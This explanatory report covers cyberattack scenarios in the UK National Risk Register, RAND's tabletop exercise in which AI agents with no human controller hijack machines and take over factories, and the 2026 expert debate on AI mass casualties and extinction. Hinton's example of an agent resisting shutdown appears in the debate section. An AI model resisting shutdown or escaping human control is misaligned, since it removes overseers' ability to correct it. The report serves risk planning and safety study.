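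The electricity scenario is much more severe. According to Professional Security, the 2023 edition states that a cyberattack could cause a total failure of the national transmission system. The 2026 guide rates a national power outage as catastrophic but unlikely. A blackout caused by hackers would presumably do as much harm as an accidental one of the same length, so at least one cyberattack scenario is probably catastrophic, even though the average rating for cyberattacks is moderate.

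A risk's ranking can depend on who assesses it. The national register ranks a pandemic above cyberattacks because a pandemic could affect everyone in the country. NHS England's *Risk management* page explains that the organisation ranks cyberattacks higher in its own registers, because it already has measures in place for a pandemic and considers a cyber incident both more likely and more damaging from its own perspective.

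### What "up to 200 deaths" means

The 2026 edition added a cyberattack on water infrastructure. In the scenario that Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes, an attacker gets into a water company's operational technology and installs destructive software, so the company can no longer monitor or control its systems. Many people lose water and wastewater services, and recovery could take several months, compared with days for the transport attack. The article gives a likelihood of 5–25%, with up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

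Multiplying these figures does not give a sound estimate of how many people such attacks will kill. The moderate band starts at 41 deaths, so the results would range from about 2 expected deaths over two years (5% of 41) to 50 (25% of 200).

The death and casualty figures match the top of the standard moderate band. Infosecurity Magazine gives the same scores for attacks on data centres and police systems, although stealing data is much less likely to kill anyone than cutting off a city's water. All three match the group average for cyberattacks on infrastructure, so the figures may not be specific to water.

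A risk can also reach the moderate band with fewer than 41 deaths, because the overall score includes costs and lost services. KPMG's £1.8 billion estimate for the rail outage would count as significant on the economic scale, although the study counted no deaths.

Even an accurate death toll for this scenario would leave out deaths from other attacks. Smaller attacks may be more common, and officials have already excluded the most extreme ones. For example, a hypothetical attack that would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening adds 10 expected deaths, even though it is too unlikely to be the planning scenario.

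Scores can also change sharply between editions. In January 2025 the government gave water infrastructure failure the lowest impact score. Eighteen months later it raised the score to the highest, after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than expected. The new water cyberattack score is also best treated as a rough estimate.

### AI and consumer devices

The 2026 edition treats AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse. The guide says AI can automate cyberattacks, making them faster and more efficient, and allow less skilled people to carry them out. The government classes AI itself as a chronic risk, a long-term problem rather than a single emergency. It assesses chronic risks separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, but officials updating the register must consider how those risks affect emergencies.

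In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government keeps all the risks under review, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). None of the new risks the government announced in July is a loss-of-control scenario. An AI agent that attacked a railway on its own could still cause the disruption described in the transport entry, since the response depends little on who sent the command. But a scenario written around human attackers might not prepare officials for an agent that kept trying new methods after they blocked the first.

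The closest entry to a mass failure of consumer devices is "digital resilience failure", which draws on the CrowdStrike outage. Infosecurity Magazine lists its effects as widespread failure of smart devices and smartphones and loss of communications, emergency services and transport. The 2026 matrix rates its impact as significant and its likelihood as 5–25% over five years. The magazine gives wider ranges, with a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic.

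In this scenario, devices stop working. Someone could die because a phone cannot call an ambulance, but that is very different from thousands of cars losing their brakes. The 2025 edition has no entry for many private cars failing at once, and none of the announced additions would change that. The transport entry covers services such as buses, trains and flights, so it would fit a shutdown of Yutong buses better than an attack on privately owned Jeeps.

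### Estimating an attack that has never happened

Officials estimate the chance of a worst-case deliberate attack on transport by judging how much attackers want to do it, how capable they are and how vulnerable the targets are, then combining these judgements into a percentage. They use this method because hardly any past attacks have been that severe, so there is little from which to calculate a base rate (how often something has happened before). For floods, they can rely partly on records of past floods.

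Base rates exist for lesser incidents. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture by Richard Horne, chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He said the centre had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% had links to states.

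At that rate, there would be about 400 incidents in two years. If incidents are independent, a 5–25% chance of at least one worst case in that time means that each incident has between about a 1 in 7,800 and a 1 in 1,400 chance of becoming one. Even if none of the 400 did, the chance per incident could still be as high as about 1 in 130, so the record is far too short to tell whether 5% or 25% is closer to the truth.

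Past incidents predict cyberattacks less reliably than floods, because attackers change their plans. A state may spend years gaining access to a railway's computers and use that access only when a war begins.

The different time periods also make the ratings hard to compare. If the danger stayed constant, a 5–25% chance over two years would become about 12–51% over five, so a cyberattack may be considerably more likely than a flood in the same likelihood band. The shorter period makes sense for a threat that changes quickly, but readers can easily miss the difference when both risks appear on one chart.

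Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. In the government's standard vocabulary, that means a chance of 80–90%. This is consistent with the register's estimate of 5–25%, because a single ransomware attack could fulfil the NCSC's forecast even if it caused little disruption.

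The NCSC also cited attacks on supermarket refrigeration as a warning about connected equipment. In October 2026, hackers changed the controls in French supermarkets so that some units rose above 50°C, and the shops had to throw away food.

### A flaw shared by several sectors

The register classifies many attacks by sector, but different sectors may use the same software. The British think tank RUSI argues that inventories of critical infrastructure miss the danger from a few digital services that many sectors depend on. Its example is Cloudflare, an internet services company whose failure can take down a significant part of the internet.

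This could make a transport attack worse than its entry in the register suggests. A rail operator might plan to use buses while its trains are stopped, and a hospital might expect patients to arrive by road. If one flawed program disables the trains, buses and hospital computers together, neither organisation can use its fallback. Adding separate estimates for transport and health would miss this, because each estimate assumes to some extent that the other sector still works.

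The new entry for digital resilience failure partly answers the criticism because it covers several sectors at once. The guide also advises companies to consider how their plans would work if, for example, power and water failed together.

### Why the government uses these scores

The Cabinet Office's announcement *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the register as a planning tool that is not meant to predict the future. It mainly argues that different emergencies need many of the same resources. A rail crash needs ambulances and surgeons whether a hacker or a broken signal caused it, so planners can prepare without knowing exactly how an attack would work. Common scales also let planners compare very different risks, and publishing the register lets outsiders challenge its assumptions.

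This is a good reason to use rough estimates for emergency planning, but a weaker reason to use them for deciding which flaws to repair. An ambulance service can prepare for 200 injured passengers without knowing why a train crashed. An engineer has to know whether the weakness was in the radio, the signalling or the restart procedure, which cannot be worked out from the average score for cyberattacks on infrastructure.

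The US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment instead discusses cyberattacks largely by attacker. WaterISAC's *The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) summarises the assessment as finding that China is the most active and persistent cyber threat to critical infrastructure, that Russia is also an advanced threat, and that criminals and activists are becoming more aggressive. This is useful for deciding whom to watch or deter, but less useful to a hospital working out how many beds to prepare.

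Recent events have made the water scenario look less remote. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office warned in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) that hackers were becoming more capable of attacking water systems, because more of the equipment controlling valves and pumps is connected to the internet. In July, the month Britain added its water entry, cyberattacks were reported on water systems in at least seven American states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). Such reports help officials judge how capable and willing attackers are, but are much less useful for estimating how many people would die if an attack succeeded.

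## RAND's exercise on an AI-run attack and the disagreement among experts

In spring 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, began running a fictional crisis exercise to find out what a government would decide once an attack had begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, called "Robot Insurgency", in which hijacked machines kill people and AI turns out to be responsible.

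### The fictional attack

Each run lasted two hours and was designed for ten to sixteen players. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on a crisis, and had to recommend a response.

In the first half, the players learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run infrastructure such as water and power. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

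The second half takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no person controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have started taking over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

Smith and colleagues do not explain how the machines killed the 26 people. They assume that every step from software to injury succeeded, including steps that no real attack on vehicles has achieved. This assumption is reasonable in an exercise about how to respond, but the exercise is therefore not evidence that such an attack would work.

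Twenty-six deaths would fall in the second-lowest of the British risk register's five bands. The players still said the attack would be an act of war if China had launched it. They worried as much about further attacks as about the deaths so far. In all four runs they asked whether more attacks were likely, and said that not knowing would push them towards a more aggressive response.

### Choosing a response without knowing the culprit

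The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. Against China, they favoured a forceful response that would also deter it from moving against Taiwan. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

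They could not do all of these at once. A government that mobilised its forces against China and then discovered the attacker was an AI agent would have antagonised the country whose help it most needed. Players in all four runs therefore wanted the United States to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also suggested setting up a private channel with China in advance.

The players listed some measures that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack: strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

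Tracing the attack would require specialists who could quickly examine an unfamiliar AI model. Players pointed out that most of these specialists work for private companies, and that the government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. A company that employs these specialists may also have something to hide if it built the agents.

Many players doubted that existing infrastructure would survive the second half of the scenario, and wanted backup systems ready beforehand. In one run, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications they planned to use to coordinate everyone else. They also concluded that the United States had no proper plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines.

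### Switching the machines off

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might control, but they doubted the government could do it. Officials would need to know which machines were in use and which were vulnerable, then get help from the companies that made and ran them, including some abroad. Some players suggested building a physical switch into each machine, in case a hijacked one ignored a remote command.

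A remote switch would also be a target for theft, because a thief could use it to stop every car in a city. A physical switch avoids that problem, but somebody has to reach each machine to use it. Stopping is also not always safe, as robotaxis showed when they stopped on Wuhan's elevated roads. The players recognised that their emergency measures could do serious harm and asked for estimates of the side effects.

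The players had even less idea how to fight the agents directly. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over an area and could disable equipment people relied on. Two groups also argued about what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would destroy machines needed for the recovery.

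### What an exercise can establish

Smith and colleagues chose an exercise because so little is known about such a crisis. Watching people argue over a decision can show what information they ask for, which of their aims conflict and what they assumed someone else had prepared. For example, participants realized that their own communications might be compromised, which a planner working alone could easily have missed.

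The exercise cannot show how likely such a crisis is, because RAND wrote the attack into the scenario used in all four runs. Smith and colleagues give no probability. They set the story in late 2025 or early 2026, and that period passed without such an attack, but they were not making a forecast. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes uncontrolled agents seem more plausible, though it involved no vehicles.

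The choice of players also limits the findings. RAND's figures for the four runs add up to 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and 11 of those took part in the fourth run. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts. A varied group helps uncover overlooked problems, which was RAND's aim, but the first three runs mostly show what analysts think officials should do. Real officials would also have more than two hours and face far higher stakes.

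Players' priorities depend partly on what their scenario leaves uncertain. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three similar exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In these, criminals misused a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed, and the players spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. The American players did not know who had attacked them and concentrated on finding out.

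Both sets of players wanted better technical analysis, stronger infrastructure and a plan agreed in advance. Those findings are more convincing because they came up in different countries and with different attackers, although RAND used the same method each time. The European players had an extra reason to want independent analysis, since they had to rely on the developer's possibly biased account of its model's risks.

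A better test of the attribution finding would be to give some players a reliable way to trace the attack and see whether they decide differently. Smith and colleagues say future runs may include one.

### Robots "a software update away"

A month before the exercise report came out, RAND published a paper on how such an attack might become possible. Two people worked on both. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if robots, including self-driving cars and drones, became widespread and somebody could control them with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.

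Their table matches three kinds of attacker with four levels of harm:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Threats to leaders, officials and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency using people, AI and robots | General warfare using people, AI and robots |
| Organised groups | Threats to opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
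| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |

Terrorists would belong in the table's middle row. Robots could let them attack repeatedly without being present, which would make them harder to identify. According to the table, even an individual could cause a mass-casualty event, but the table lists no probabilities, so this is a claim about what might be possible. It has no row for an AI acting alone, although the paper discusses that case elsewhere.

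Some of the paper's worst examples depend on explosives. In one, robots and driverless vehicles carry them into a port area while other vehicles block the emergency services. As with the pagers in Lebanon, someone would first have to obtain the explosives and load them.

According to the paper, millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". One update could plausibly reach all of a single maker's products, since a carmaker can already change the software in its whole fleet. But an update for one maker's robots won't normally run on another's, so an attacker would need many break-ins to reach millions of different machines. AI agents might make those break-ins easier.

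Vermeer and colleagues say that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid. Their worst case involves robots that can move around freely, handle objects skilfully and run AGI on their own computers. Most robots in use today cannot do all three. However, the robots may not need to run the AI themselves, because an attacker could run it elsewhere and send instructions over a network. The flaw in Unitree's robots shows that attackers can already take over some walking robots.

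### Safeguards in three layers

Vermeer and colleagues propose safeguards in three layers. The first is design: robots should stay safe when they malfunction, so that a car heads for the roadside or a drone for a landing area. The second is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is the law, which could make manufacturers liable for harm, require certain standards and ban the most dangerous combinations of features, such as weapons on civilian robots.

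Some of the paper's suggestions would work even if an attacker had full control of the software. If a robot's motor is too weak to crush a hand, an attacker can't make it crush one. More broadly, the paper recommends that makers leave out any strength, speed, sensors or computing power that a robot doesn't need for its job.

Other suggestions offer less protection. One is for robots to accept updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station. This would prevent an update from failing in the middle of a task, but, as with parked cars, a harmful update could still take effect later.

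Two of the ideas also work against each other. The paper suggests banning most wireless connections to moving robots, but also requiring wireless receivers so that people can take control in an emergency, keep robots away from dangerous sites or shut them down. Each receiver gives attackers another possible way in. A false "keep away" signal could also send robots somewhere they should not go, much as false satellite signals can mislead an aircraft.

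Vermeer and colleagues concede that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if people applied them properly. They also doubt that any broad restriction would avoid economic costs, because the abilities that make a robot useful, such as the strength to lift a patient out of bed, also make it dangerous. They therefore prefer restrictions that depend on the setting. A robot vacuum cleaner might need few rules in a home but be banned from a military command centre.

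They want governments to act before robots become common, while designs are still cheap to change. Security rules for cars arrived after makers had sold millions of vehicles that the rules do not cover, which supports their case. But regulators who act early may restrict the wrong features, because nobody yet knows which robots people will buy.

Both RAND projects received money from donors, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

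### Bill Gates's billion deaths

The public argument became much more prominent in September 2026. On 27 September, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC that AI could lead to events causing "a billion deaths", according to Financial Express' *Bill Gates warns of 'billion deaths'*. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him calling AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near".

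Hijacked vehicles could not plausibly kill a billion people. Consumer Watchdog's higher estimate for an attack on cars was one death for every 1,000 vulnerable vehicles. At that rate, a billion deaths would require a trillion cars, several hundred times as many as exist. Business Today's *Bill Gates warns AI could trigger events causing ‘billion deaths’* names biological threats as one of Gates's major concerns. They are a far more plausible cause of that many deaths, because a disease can spread from the first victims to people the attacker never reached.

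In the Tom's Guide article *Bill Gates warned everyone that AI could cause a billion deaths*, David Linthicum, a specialist in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity, replied that such a catastrophe was possible in theory but "highly unlikely". Gates's views are closer to Linthicum's than the headlines suggest. Asked whether AI was already out of control, Gates said no, because it does not yet control millions of robots and people can still switch computers off.

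### Whether the attacker has to be a person

Gates believes the greatest present danger is people who use AI with bad intent. He says small groups can now do what only the largest countries' cyberattack teams could do before. He thinks AI has largely removed what used to be the hard step, finding enough skilled people.

Linthicum is more afraid of incompetence, such as companies deploying AI without proper controls. He gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

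Financial Express reports the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, whereas a much smarter one would understand that its creators did not want that. Hinton is more concerned that an AI could adopt smaller goals that help it with its main task. For instance, an agent that had learned to avoid being switched off might resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to that task.

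These views matter for prevention, but much less for the machine that receives the command. Vetting customers, for example, might stop a terrorist from using a commercial model but would do nothing about a careless engineer.

### Whether AI can get control of enough machines

Linthicum thinks carrying out such an attack would be harder than thinking of it. To cause deaths on the scale Gates describes, an AI would need control over infrastructure, weapons, supply chains or biological systems, and the ability to act without people intervening. He expects this to require "massive integration failures", poor governance and deliberate misuse.

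Linthicum's argument is strongest where several independent failures would have to coincide. But he also says that companies are already making bad decisions about AI, so he cannot rely on good management to prevent them. Many apparently separate mistakes could also come from one widely used supplier with poor security.

Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* makes the related argument that stories about superintelligent machines confuse intelligence with power. Even a brilliant AI trying to cover the planet in factories would need planning permission, and objectors would take it to court or block the bulldozers.

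That argument works well against an AI that has to build everything it needs in public. It is less persuasive if the machines are already in homes and on the roads, which is the future that Vermeer and colleagues worry about. The AI would then need access to existing machines, and planning officers could not stop it by refusing permission to build. It would still be limited by what those machines can physically do.

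### Whether people could stop it in time

Gates says that a "kill switch" for AI would not be enough, and wants laws that require AI systems to be monitored and their actions recorded. Linthicum agrees that a switch would not be enough, saying it helps only if people know when to use it, can reach it and use it before the damage is done.

The main difficulty with vehicles is timing, because switching off an AI agent will not restore a car's brakes if the agent has already installed harmful software in the car. In the second half of RAND's exercise, the agents have also spread around the world, so there is no single computer to switch off.

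Linthicum recommends limiting what each AI can access, isolating important systems, requiring human approval for risky actions and making equipment fail safely. Most of these measures work before anyone notices an attack, so they do not depend on a quick reaction. The exception is human approval, which can prevent a single bad decision but may break down when thousands of machines request it at once, as happened with Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Linthicum goes too far when he says a kill switch "does nothing for safety", since by his own account it can help when the damage is slow enough.

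### Many deaths and human extinction

Much of the dispute in 2026 was about whether AI could cause human extinction, a far stronger claim than that it could cause mass casualties. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company with a public warning.

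Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must also accept at least a 10% chance that AI will kill more than 50 people, because extinction would include that. The figure doesn't specify how AI would cause those deaths, and someone who rejects it could still expect a deadly attack on infrastructure.

Two MIT Technology Review journalists took roughly these positions when readers asked whether AI would kill them. In *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* (2026), the Japanese edition of their answers, Grace Huckins writes that AI-equipped drones have already killed people in Ukraine and that AI-assisted attacks on hospitals will soon claim victims. She considers extinction unlikely but takes the warnings seriously, because the people making them have been disturbingly accurate about AI's abilities and how hard it is to make it behave as people want.

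Her colleague, a journalist, says that AI will not kill everyone and treats the idea as science fiction. According to Business Today's summary of the argument, there is no realistic path to extinction with present-day AI. But the colleague also thinks an attack on critical infrastructure by a swarm of AI agents, though still unlikely, seems less far-fetched than it once did. Despite their disagreement about extinction, the two mostly agree about smaller disasters.

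Huckins has a fair point about the warnings, but a good record in one area may not carry over to another. Someone who correctly predicted that AI would become good at hacking has not shown that they understand how a train's brakes respond. The most important forecasts here concern physical damage, and there have been few cases to test them against.

Michael Vermeer, who worked on both RAND documents, is sceptical about AI causing human extinction. According to the summary of his Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025), "it wouldn't be that easy". This is compatible with his concern about robots, because an attack in one crowded city could kill hundreds of people, whereas extinction would require killing about eight billion, including those who live far from any connected machine.
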